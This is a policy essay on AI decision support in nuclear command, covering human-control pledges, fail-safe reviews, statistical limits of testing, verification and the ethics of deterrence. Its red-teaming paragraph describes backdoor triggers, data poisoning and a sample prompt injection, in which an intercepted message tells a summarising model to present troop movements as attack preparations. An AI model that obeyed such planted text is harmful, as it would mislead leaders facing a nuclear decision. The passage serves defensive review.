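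The conference failed for other reasons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected. Delegates also disagreed about whether reducing nuclear risks should be a step towards disarmament. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the last draft to a decision. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is due in 2031.

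Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. This may be true of Russia, the only state they name as objecting to the paragraph. It is less convincing for the other four nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (the United States, China, Britain and France), which had already promised some form of human control.

Two more UN meetings have taken place since then. In June 2026 governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine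 of those states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The five nuclear-weapon states do not seem to have issued a joint statement on AI. In September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that they had held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. In November, Arms Control Today reported that they had consulted one another, though apparently without publishing a text on the subject. The magazine's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that would turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

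### What a formal human decision leaves open

Suppose that a satellite reports a launch. AI software rates the warning as high confidence and writes the summary that the president's advisers read. It also ranks the prepared strike options and shows the top three, none of which is to wait for radar confirmation. The president has seven minutes and chooses the second option. Because a person made the decision, the government has kept the promise that China and the United States made in 2024 to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AI has influenced the president's beliefs, options and time to decide.

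Parts of this example are close to current practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the current head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast amounts of data. He did not say that they advise on launching weapons. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, worries that faster processing will weaken human oversight of both war plans and the final decision. Commanders could then receive lists of options written by an algorithm, with no room for a more creative solution.

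At a forum described by Karim (2026) in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, the Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto similarly warned that AI's speed could leave less time for deliberation and de-escalation, though he accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately.

Leaders already depend on summaries and options that other people prepare, and a president who chooses from a list drawn up by officers is still in control in the ordinary sense. An objection to using AI for this work should therefore rest on whether anyone can find out how the list was produced and change it in time, not just on the fact that the president didn't prepare it. An officer who drafted an option can explain why another is missing, but the explanation a language model produces may not be the real reason for its answer.

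Diplomats working on autonomous conventional weapons have gone further in defining control. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states listed what people need to have control: enough information about the system and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks, and interrupt it or turn it off. A reviewer can adapt this list to nuclear decision support by asking for evidence on each point.

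| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should block approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs did AI produce or change? | A label on every item that officers and leaders see, with a link to the original data | Staff cannot say which scores or sentences came from a model |
| Who can challenge an output? | A named post, a data source that the software has not processed, and the results of timed exercises | The challenger sees only the software's own summary |
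| Which options can the software leave out? | The full list before ranking, and a way to add to it | The menu does not include waiting |
| How long does the leader have to decide? | Timed exercises with and without the software | Commanders have moved the deadline forward by the time saved |
| What happens when someone switches it off? | An unannounced shutdown during an exercise | Crews cannot do the work without it |

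The shutdown exercise may be the most informative. A crew that has relied on the software for years may have lost the skill to read raw sensor data, and if so, nobody will dare to turn it off during a crisis. The exercise would also show how the rest of the system responds when the software's output disappears. A warning system should never treat the loss of an AI tool's output as evidence of an attack, because the cause could be a power cut or a software update.

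### A review before deployment

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, wants all nuclear-armed states to cover AI in what it calls fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* names three assumptions behind past reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It adds that few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI.

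The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* is more specific about who in the American government should do what. Together, the two proposals suggest an order in which to do the work, though neither is a complete procedure.

Reviewers would begin by listing every function in which AI could affect a nuclear decision. For each one, they would record the input data, the exact model version, who reads its output and the fallback if the model fails. The list has to include functions outside the command system, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting to influence how leaders interpret a warning. An intelligence agency's summary tool, for example, may belong on the list even if the agency bought it for other work.

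The next step is to rank the functions by the harm a wrong output could do and the time available to catch it. The federation's memo gives the example of AI that models how warheads age. An error in such a model is unlikely to start a war, though a poorly secured model could leak weapons data. Early warning and decision support rank much higher because people must act on their outputs quickly.

In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) instead proposed scoring the models and placing a moratorium on high-risk ones, with large language models as her main concern. Models have become much more reliable since then, which weakens the case for a moratorium based on model type alone. A ranking by function stays useful for longer because improving the model doesn't change the consequences of a false warning. The model's reliability can then help determine whether it is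 good enough for a function of that rank.

Testing should use data and conditions close to real operations. For nuclear warning, some tests must therefore use secret data and take place inside government. The memo also calls for tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These are meant to find out whether automation bias leads operators to merely watch the system instead of making decisions, which an accuracy score for the software alone would not show.

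Reviewers should then deliberately try to make the system fail, which is known as red-teaming. Besides poisoning the training data, attackers might tamper with the code so that a particular signal triggers a wrong answer. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document. For example, an intercepted message might contain a line instructing the model to describe all troop movements as preparations for attack, and the model may follow it while summarising the file. The red team should attack the operators' procedures too, because a forged telephone call confirming the false summary could do as much damage as the summary.

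Barriers have to limit the harm from attacks that the red team did not think of. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. One such barrier is a one-way data link, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Sensor data could reach an AI tool, but the tool could send nothing back to the sensors or on to the launch network. Its results would appear on a separate screen for a person to read. The tool would also have no access to the codes that authenticate an order.

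These barriers are effective against software that sends an order by itself, but a person who believes a false assessment can still send one. They must also not block a genuine order, since a government that feared this would look for ways around them. Putting barriers around the AI tools is therefore safer than adding new automatic checks to the launch network.

Someone then has to approve or refuse the system. The memo would have STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office apply the framework. It would also give that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear weapons policy between the defence and energy departments. They have the expertise, but STRATCOM would be judging tools that it wants to use. The independence that the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks for would help correct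 this if outside reviewers with security clearances could see the failed tests and delay approval. The approval should name the official responsible, the exact version, the permitted uses and its expiry date.

After any change to the model, the sensors or the way officers use the output, the affected functions should go through the review again. This will be expensive for commercial models because their makers update them often. Commanders could freeze one version for a year or two, as long as they can still fix security flaws.

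### How many tests would be enough

Even a perfect test record says little about very rare failures. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

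The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The last column of the table assumes 100 crews, each running half-hour exercises for 2,000 hours a year.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time for 100 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 hours |
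| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 months |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 7.5 years |

A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the crews would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. A software update could make all the earlier trials irrelevant.

American crews track about 78,000 potential missile events a year, so a program that misjudged only one in a million would still make a mistake about every 13 years. Other sensors and people would catch most of these mistakes before they did harm, but one could coincide with a crisis.

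Software can be tested much faster without crews than with them. At one simulated warning a second, three million trials would take about five weeks. But the formula requires trials that are independent and realistic. If engineers produce three million trials by making small changes to 1,000 basic scenarios, and the system's failures depend mainly on the scenario, the trials provide closer to 1,000 trials' worth of evidence. A simulator that left out sunlight reflecting off high clouds could have tested the Soviet warning satellites three million times without finding the fault that Petrov encountered.

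The formula does not help against a deliberate attack. An enemy would search for an input that makes the system fail and then use it, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs would offer little protection.

Small tests can still rule out systems that are plainly unfit. Jensen and colleagues found that language models switched between nuclear and non-nuclear advice on about a quarter of prompts, and a few dozen prompts would usually reveal a fault that common. Testing can justify rejecting a system much more easily than trusting it with a decision where a single error could be disastrous.

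Designers can support stronger reliability claims by combining separate channels. If two warning channels each fail no more than once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, both will fail together no more than about once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each channel without a failure would support the individual rates. Proving the combined rate directly would again take three million trials, so the argument depends on physically separating the channels and giving them different sensors, software and staff. Reviewers can inspect that separation, although they can never be sure that they have found every link between the channels.

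The same limit applies to people, since no officer has passed three million realistic tests and the history of false alarms is far too short to show how often officers make mistakes. But officers tend to make different mistakes, while a government could install the same model in every command post and get the same error in all of them at once.

### What rivals could check

A government's own reviewers can examine its software, but a rival usually cannot. Under New START, inspectors could visit missile bases and count warheads. Such inspections would work less well for software, because a missile is large and takes a long time to build, while a program can be copied in seconds and replaced after the inspectors leave. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

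Inspecting the code would create new dangers. A rival that studied warning software could learn which launches it misses, or how to trigger a false alarm. Inspectors might also learn little about how the software behaves in general, because a large neural network consists of billions of numbers that even its developers cannot fully interpret.

Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A program can calculate a short digital fingerprint from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Two governments could jointly test a model at a secure site, record its fingerprint and check later that the file had not changed. A matching fingerprint would not show that the file was the one running in the command centre, or that no other program was running beside it. The owner would also have to repeat the process after each security patch.

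Physical barriers are easier to inspect. Engineers from both sides could take apart a one-way link chosen at random from a batch and confirm that it passes data in only one direction. But they would need access to the other country's most secret rooms to check whether somebody had laid a second cable around an installed link.

Outsiders can check the position of weapons better than the behaviour of software. Storing warheads away from missiles prevents a quick launch whatever a program does, and satellites can watch the storage sites and the roads to them. Inspectors can confirm what the sites contain if both governments agree. This limit would not cover submarines on patrol, because their missiles carry warheads and governments want to keep the submarines' positions secret.

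Other limits would have to rest on declarations, because a rival could not directly observe whether AI wrote the president's briefing, whether officers may ignore a confidence score, or how much time the leader had in the last exercise. A treaty like the one the Rome Declaration of July 2026 calls for could make these declarations legally binding, but a rival still could not directly observe whether they were being followed.

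Independent auditors could make declarations more credible. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and on their safeguards, and independent auditors to check whether the officials follow best practice. Auditors with security clearances could examine systems that foreign inspectors would never see. A rival might suspect the auditors of hiding problems, so it would help if their public summaries included some failed tests and what officials did about them, since a government could easily invent a report that every system passed.

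Governments can also compare methods without revealing their own systems. Saltini recommended that officials discuss keeping people in control while unofficial groups of experts work on practical ways to ensure human oversight. American, Chinese and Russian specialists could test a commercial model that none of their militaries uses, agree on what counts as a failure, and practise switching the model off during a simulated alarm. To do this, they would have to settle what each of them means by human control.

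## Preventing nuclear war or eliminating nuclear weapons as the moral aim

All the safeguards described so far, including independent sensors, protected dissent and one-way data links, are forms of risk reduction: they lower the chance of nuclear use without requiring any state to disarm. People who accept the technical case for them can still disagree about the goal. For those who hold the prevention position, the first moral aim is to keep nuclear war from happening, whether or not the weapons remain. Supporters of the elimination position put abolishing the weapons first, because they believe that possessing them or threatening their use is wrong or cannot stay safe.

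Roberts (2023), in *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, describes two camps with "much acrimony but little engagement" between them. One argues that the human cost of a nuclear war makes even possessing the weapons immoral. The other argues that a government's duty to protect its people morally obliges it to deter attack. Roberts, who once directed nuclear policy at the Pentagon, thinks this standoff does little to help the people who maintain the weapons, who may feel bound both to keep the deterrent effective and to help create the conditions for eliminating it.

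Many people want both to prevent nuclear war and to eliminate nuclear weapons, and differ only on which comes first. The order matters when the aims conflict. Someone who puts prevention first would keep the weapons indefinitely if that made war least likely. Someone who puts elimination first might accept a higher risk of war for a few years to get rid of the weapons permanently, or might refuse to threaten mass killing regardless of how that affected the risk of war.

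### Nuclear use as the greater evil

Nye (2023), a political scientist who was in charge of American nonproliferation policy under President Carter, makes an influential case for prevention in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. He judges a policy by its motives, means and consequences, as the just war tradition does. Self-defence is a just but limited motive, so it cannot justify an ideological crusade. As for means, governments must never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons and must minimise harm to innocent people. As for consequences, they should reduce the risk of nuclear war now and their reliance on the weapons over time.

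Nye has no formula for weighing these against one another, but he considers the use of nuclear weapons worse than their existence. He therefore thinks policy should concentrate on making use less likely. He calls abolition a worthy long-term goal that the nine nuclear-armed states are unlikely to reach soon.

Nye's argument centres on what he calls the usability paradox. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, but making them easier to use also makes it more likely that somebody will use them by mistake or in haste. The United States once deployed the Honest John, a nuclear rocket small enough to carry on a truck, and retired it partly because such weapons were hard to control. Nye warns against both the "hawk's hair trigger", a danger that a faster launch sequence increases, and the "owl's frozen safety catch", which could result from a safeguard that might block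 a genuine order.

Nye's case depends on deterrence having worked. He credits it with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers in four centuries. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball, arguing that the leaders of August 1914 might have held back if they could have seen what 1918 would look like. The best reply is that nobody can rerun history without the weapons to check. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, accepted that Moscow had not attacked NATO but called it an unprovable assumption that nuclear weapons were indispensable to that result. The Cuban missile crisis supports both sides, since even a slight prospect of nuclear war restrained Kennedy, but the crisis was itself about nuclear missiles.

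People who put prevention first also disagree about which wars matter most. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would concentrate on the largest wars because only those might threaten human survival. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) argues for preventing any use of nuclear weapons, because a single explosion could lead to a larger war or weaken the norm against using them, and nobody can say how likely either is. It also warns that calling some nuclear wars small makes them easier to contemplate. This is a reason to be cautious about any planning tool that presents a limited nuclear strike as an acceptable option.

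### The fear of a disarmed world

In 2007 and 2008, four former senior American officials, including Henry Kissinger, revived serious discussion of abolishing nuclear weapons with two newspaper articles. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) was a response to them. Schelling, an economist who had helped found deterrence theory, thought the proposal's supporters had not looked hard enough at what a world without nuclear weapons would be like.

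In a passage that First Things (2009) reproduced, Schelling imagines that the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries have given up their nuclear weapons but keep plans to rebuild them very quickly. They would hold drills, select targets among each other's nuclear facilities and stay on high alert. He concludes that this would be "a nervous world", in which any war could become nuclear because "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

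The argument is that a small advantage matters more when arsenals are small. Ten hidden warheads would gain a country almost nothing against a rival with a thousand, since the rival could still retaliate, but they could decide a war against a rival with none. Inspectors would therefore have to be more thorough as arsenals approached zero, because cheating would bring the greatest advantage then. Bollfrass (2009) argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling must assume both that nobody could verify abolition and that nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a major crisis.

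Supporters of elimination can reply that Schelling compares a disarmed world with a calm nuclear-armed one, when he should compare it with the present. Roughly 2,100 warheads are on high alert today, and any crisis between two nuclear-armed states is already a nuclear crisis. In a disarmed world, rebuilding a weapon would probably take weeks or months. A false alarm caused by a faulty chip or sunlight on a cloud might lead a state to start rebuilding, but it could not start a nuclear war within half an hour. Disarmament would therefore leave more time to find mistakes, but it would also increase the reward for moving first. Which effect is larger depends on how fast states could rebuild and how soon others would notice, and technical work could reduce the uncertainty about both.

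Whether disarmament lasts may also depend on why states disarmed. Mian, in *Beyond the Security Debate*, expects that governments that give up their weapons only to gain an advantage over their rivals would look for substitutes and keep the option of rebuilding. If governments disarmed because they had come to regard the weapons as a crime, the public and the courts would help restrain them from rebuilding. Mian would have the International Court of Justice decide whether a state had cheated and the UN Security Council enforce the decision. But a frightened government may ignore a court, and Mian acknowledges that the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear disarmament has had little effect on the nuclear-armed states.

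Without nuclear weapons, countries might also fight more conventional wars. Nye accepts that, other things being equal, the safer people feel from nuclear war, the less nuclear weapons deter conventional war. Conventional war between great powers killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, so even a modest increase in its likelihood could offset some of the benefit of abolition.

Recent conflicts weaken the argument that nuclear weapons prevent war, but do not refute it. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 although both have nuclear weapons. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine, so nuclear weapons can protect a conventional attacker as well as deter one. Neither case shows how many wars between great powers the weapons have prevented.

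### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

One argument for eliminating nuclear weapons does not depend on any forecast. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985), a British philosopher who is not a pacifist, argues that nuclear deterrence is murderous because it requires a readiness to kill millions of civilians. In his view, a government should compare a dangerous policy with the alternatives, and may find it the least dangerous choice, but should give up a murderous policy whatever the alternatives.

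Kenny thinks the strongest answer is that a government could threaten only armed forces, transport and command posts. Civilians would die, but their deaths would not be the purpose and might be outweighed by the harm that the threat prevents. Kenny doubts that deaths would stay low enough. In a British exercise that assumed attacks on five targets around the edge of London and none in the centre, the simulated death toll in the area reached about five million within two months. He adds that a limited attack would stay limited only if the enemy feared a massive one, which the defenders of this strategy say they would never carry out.

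Since then, weapons have become more accurate and warheads smaller, so an attack on a ship or an isolated missile silo need not kill millions directly. But a state that wants to deter by threatening only such attacks must still persuade its opponent that losing those targets would be unbearable, and must have some reason to think that the war would not escalate beyond them.

Another defence grants that retaliation would be wrong and holds that threatening it can still be right. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gives the classic analysis. He describes a defender who correctly believes that four conditions hold:

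1. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people. A bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would do roughly equal harm, or the retaliation would do less.
4. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation another 50 million. Without a real intention to retaliate, the chance of attack is 20%, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. With the intention, the chance falls to 1%, so the expected number is 1 million even if retaliation always follows. Forming the intention therefore looks like the right choice, even though carrying it out after an attack would add 50 million deaths and save nobody.

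It therefore seems right to intend something that would be wrong to do. That contradicts the principle, which most people accept, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka explains that we normally judge an intention by the act it leads to. A deterrent intention is unusual because it affects other people before anyone carries it out, and nobody ever has to carry it out if it succeeds.

Kavka finds two further problems. A rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, because they would know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To form it, they would have to become worse, for instance by coming to value revenge above innocent lives. It could then be right to corrupt oneself on purpose, and wrong for an already vengeful leader to reform. A defender might instead hand the decision to somebody eager to retaliate or to an automatic system,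 but would still be responsible for doing so.

Kavka thinks bluffing, or threatening to retaliate without intending to, would usually be a promising alternative, so few real situations meet all four conditions for the paradox. A nuclear-armed state might be an exception, because its plans involve thousands of people and a secret decision never to retaliate could leak. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, likewise warns against assuming that every case of deterrence presents the paradox. Forming the intention to retaliate could also be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work.

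Kenny argues that making the intention conditional does not make it acceptable. Intending to imprison someone if a court convicts them is acceptable only because imprisoning a convicted person is acceptable. He concedes that a president need not have decided to retaliate, since leaving the option open may be enough to deter. In that case, he argues, the wrong lies further down the chain of command, where officers must be willing to carry out a massacre if ordered. Kavka had replied to an earlier version of this argument that it applies the ordinary rule about intentions in the kind of case where the rule is most doubtful.

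Better evidence cannot settle this exchange, because one side holds that readiness to commit a massacre is wrong in itself, and the other that preventing a massacre can justify that readiness. Kenny observes that cabinets in earlier wars had time to change their minds, but that in a nuclear war the plans and attitudes formed in peacetime would largely determine what happened. On either view, whoever writes the list of strike options therefore shares the moral responsibility long before any crisis.

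### Catholic teaching since 1983

The Roman Catholic Church has publicly considered these arguments for more than four decades, and its position has moved towards eliminating nuclear weapons. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself.

The following year, the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied his judgement to American policy. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) gives deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. It accepts deterrence only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, and so rejects plans to fight and win a long nuclear war. A state may have enough weapons to deter, but may not seek superiority. Each new weapon or change of doctrine must be judged by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely. The bishops also opposed ever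 using nuclear weapons first.

The bishops held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even to deter a nuclear war. Officials assured them that the United States did not target the Soviet population as such. But the bishops also learned that American plans listed 60 military targets within Moscow, and officials agreed that a large attack on military targets would kill nearly as many people as an attack on cities. The bishops judged such an attack disproportionate, whatever its planners intended.

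One passage anticipates the debate about software in nuclear command. The bishops wanted stronger command and control to prevent inadvertent and unauthorised use, and warned that more sophisticated systems must not become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning". They also asked how anyone could rule out computer errors during a nuclear war when such errors already happened in peacetime.

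Some bishops objected that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament and that governments might use even a conditional acceptance of it to justify building more weapons. Later popes moved closer to their view. According to the Catholic magazine America, Benedict XVI in 2006 called the continued reliance on deterrence "baneful" and "completely fallacious".

In November 2017 his successor, Pope Francis (2017), went further in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, condemning not only threats to use nuclear weapons but also "their very possession". Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Francis had not firmly condemned possession before. Francis's reasons included the humanitarian effects, the risk of an accidental detonation and the "false sense of security" that the weapons create. The Arms Control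 Association's *ACT Preview* adds two more reasons, the cost of the weapons and the failure to make progress on disarmament. In 2026 Leo XIV returned to the question in an encyclical, which is a more formal kind of teaching than an address.

Francis's condemnation can be understood as following from the condition set in the 1980s. If deterrence was acceptable only as a step towards disarmament, it would no longer be acceptable once governments stopped moving towards it. Whether they had stopped by 2017 is partly a factual question. Nuclear-armed states had cut their arsenals from some 50,000 warheads at the Cold War peak, by Nye's figures, to about 13,000 by 2023. But they were also modernising the weapons they kept, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces has since expired.

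Better safeguards could weaken his argument about accidents by reducing the danger of them, but would not answer his objection that the weapons serve "a mentality of fear" affecting the whole human race, since even a perfectly safe deterrent would work by fear.

### Risk imposed without consent

The risk of nuclear war extends to people who had no say in accepting it. Michael May, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, thinks that deterrence kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Roberts's collection, he nevertheless questions whether a policy can be moral if it holds whole populations hostage to a mistaken decision, a failed message or an accident. He concludes that deterrence by itself cannot be moral, because it does not improve the situation that made it necessary.

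Voters in a nuclear-armed democracy can try to change its nuclear policy, but people in the 184 United Nations members without nuclear weapons cannot vote on it, and neither can future generations. A large nuclear war would harm many of them even if no missile landed nearby. *The Challenge of Peace* quotes a study by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which found that winds would spread radiation over vast areas and that no nation's medical services could care for the survivors.

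Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) made a humanitarian case that started from what a nuclear explosion does to people, whereas diplomats had usually started from the balance of forces between states. Francis credited the treaty mainly to an alliance of governments, civil society, international organisations, churches and scientists. He also stressed the testimony of people who survived Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests. He saw the treaty as closing a gap in the law, since other conventions already banned chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster bombs.

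Mian traces the legal argument back to January 1946, when the UN General Assembly's first resolution called for eliminating atomic weapons. In 1961 the Assembly described their use as "a crime against mankind and civilization". In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

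The treaty binds only its members, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Its defenders can answer that a ban also works by changing what people find acceptable. Mian points to research on the "nuclear taboo", the norm that has helped prevent nuclear use since 1945, and credits social movements with strengthening it. Nye also values this norm highly but wants to preserve it without requiring immediate abolition.

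A stronger objection to the argument from consent is that disarmament also imposes risks. An Estonian or a South Korean might face a greater danger of invasion if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, and nobody would have asked for their consent either. Nye similarly argues that future generations are owed a high chance of survival and roughly equal access to freedom and other important values, but that no policy could give them a life without risk. Consent therefore cannot decide the matter alone, because every policy exposes somebody to a danger they did not choose.

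The theologian Paul Ramsey tried to explain what is wrong with deterrence by comparing it to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. This would be a monstrous way to use the babies even if it reduced road deaths. Nye replies that most citizens do not feel anything like the distress the babies would. That answers only part of the objection, because a baby who slept through every journey would still be in danger for other people's benefit.

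The argument is strongest against risks that deterrence does not need. If a state's submarines can survive an attack, its government would struggle to explain to a foreigner why it also keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. Someone who puts preventing nuclear war first has the same reason to remove that danger.

### How a small annual risk adds up

Supporters of elimination also argue that any lasting risk eventually comes due. The calculation starts with the chance of getting through each year without a nuclear war. If the chance of war is the same every year, then:

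chance of at least one nuclear war = 1 − (1 − annual chance)^number of years

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of war. The table applies the same method to other cases. All the rates are illustrative, because nobody knows the true one.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of war within a century |
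|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 63% |
| 0.5% throughout | 39% |
| 1% for 30 years, then elimination and no further risk | 26% |
| 0.5% for 30 years, then elimination and no further risk | 14% |
| 1% for 30 years, then elimination with a 0.5% annual chance of rearmament and nuclear war | 48% |
| 1% in the first year, then one-fifth lower each year | 5% |

Supporters of elimination can point out that halving the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% still leaves a 39% chance of war over a century and 63% over two. If elimination took 30 years and then removed the danger completely, the chance would stay at 26%. Elimination would leave a lower chance of war over the century than halving the risk immediately, as long as it took less than about 50 years.

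People who put prevention first focus on the 26% risk of nuclear war that builds up during the 30-year wait for abolition. Halving the annual risk during those years would cut that figure to 14%, so safer warning systems are valuable even to someone certain that abolition is coming. Supporters of prevention can also question whether a disarmed world would be free of risk. If its annual chance of rearmament and nuclear war were above about 0.28%, eliminating nuclear weapons after 30 years would leave a higher risk of nuclear war over the century than halving the present annual risk.

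The last row of the table comes from the physicist Richard Garwin, whom Nye quotes. If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk over all time is only about 5%. A risk that never reaches zero therefore need not make war inevitable. But such a rapid decline is very demanding, since it means cutting the annual risk about a hundredfold in 21 years. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, the total would be about 39%.

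Nye also objects that nuclear crises are not like independent coin flips. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the crisis of 1962 had frightened both leaders. This is a good objection to assuming a constant rate, but the calculation can allow for it:

chance of no war = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here each p is the chance of war in one year, given that none has happened before. Learning from a crisis lowers the later values, while a new arms race or a lapsed treaty may raise them. Stated correctly, the argument is that war will eventually happen if the annual risk doesn't fall quickly enough. This applies to a disarmed world too, because people would still know how to build the weapons.

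History does little to establish the starting rate. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That would be very likely if the annual chance of nuclear war were a constant 0.1%, but there would still be about a 5% chance of it if the annual rate were 3.6%. Over a century, the lower rate gives a 10% chance of nuclear war and the higher one 97%. The calculation also counts a war with one nuclear explosion the same as a war with thousands, so it doesn't account for the benefit of having fewer weapons. It excludes conventional wars as well.

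### Disagreements about facts and about values

Kenny illustrates how defenders of deterrence weighed the risks during the Cold War. Suppose that nuclear war is ten times as bad as Soviet domination, that deterrence carries a 1% risk of war, and that unilateral disarmament makes domination virtually certain. If the harm of domination is 1, the expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for deterrence and about 1 for disarmament, so deterrence looks ten times better.

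Changing either a factual assumption or a value judgment can reverse the result. If disarming carried only a 5% chance of domination, its expected harm would be 0.05, half that of deterrence. If the original probabilities held but nuclear war were 1,000 times as bad as domination, deterrence would have an expected harm of 10 and disarmament 1. Two people who reach opposite conclusions may therefore disagree about only one number, and they can't resolve their disagreement until they know which one it is.

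| Disagreement | Facts or values? | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has deterrence prevented wars between great powers? | Facts | Archives showing what leaders feared when they held back |
| Would a disarmed world race to rearm? | Facts | Studies of how fast states could rebuild and how soon inspectors would notice |
| How bad is domination compared with nuclear war? | Mostly values | Evidence about both outcomes can inform the answer but not supply it |
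| Who may impose a risk on people who did not consent? | Mostly values | Knowing whether the people at risk also benefit |
| Is it wrong to threaten a massacre in order to prevent one? | Values | No measurement |

Some of the factual questions may stay open for decades. Until they are settled, people have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which is another question of values. Nye would require a reasonable prospect of success before governments take a large step such as abolition. Mian would require any state that keeps nuclear weapons to explain why its security depends on the ability to commit a crime against humanity.

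Kenny tests whether his disagreement with defenders of deterrence is moral by asking them what a leader should do if deterrence fails and the choice is between retaliating and giving in. If they say the leader should give in, he considers that they agree with him morally, and they can go on to discuss "risk and danger and expense". If they say the leader should retaliate, no improvement in warning systems or inspections will bring them to agree with him.

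## Whether making nuclear weapons safer helps or delays their elimination

People who mainly want to prevent nuclear war and people who mainly want to eliminate nuclear weapons can both support a better warning system, but they may disagree about its long-term effect. Better decision support could help the world survive the decades that disarmament might take, but it could also make nuclear arsenals look safe enough to keep.

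Nuclear-armed states present safety as evidence that they can be trusted with their weapons. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, argues that the United States, Britain and France have a particular duty to promote fail-safe reviews because they claim to be responsible nuclear-weapon states. Supporters of prevention can use that claim to hold the three governments to a high standard, but supporters of elimination may worry that a government will use a good review to justify keeping its arsenal.

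The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that campaigns for disarmament (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), also rejects the idea that safety should come before disarmament. Its *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024) argues that the failure to disarm is contributing to the present danger.

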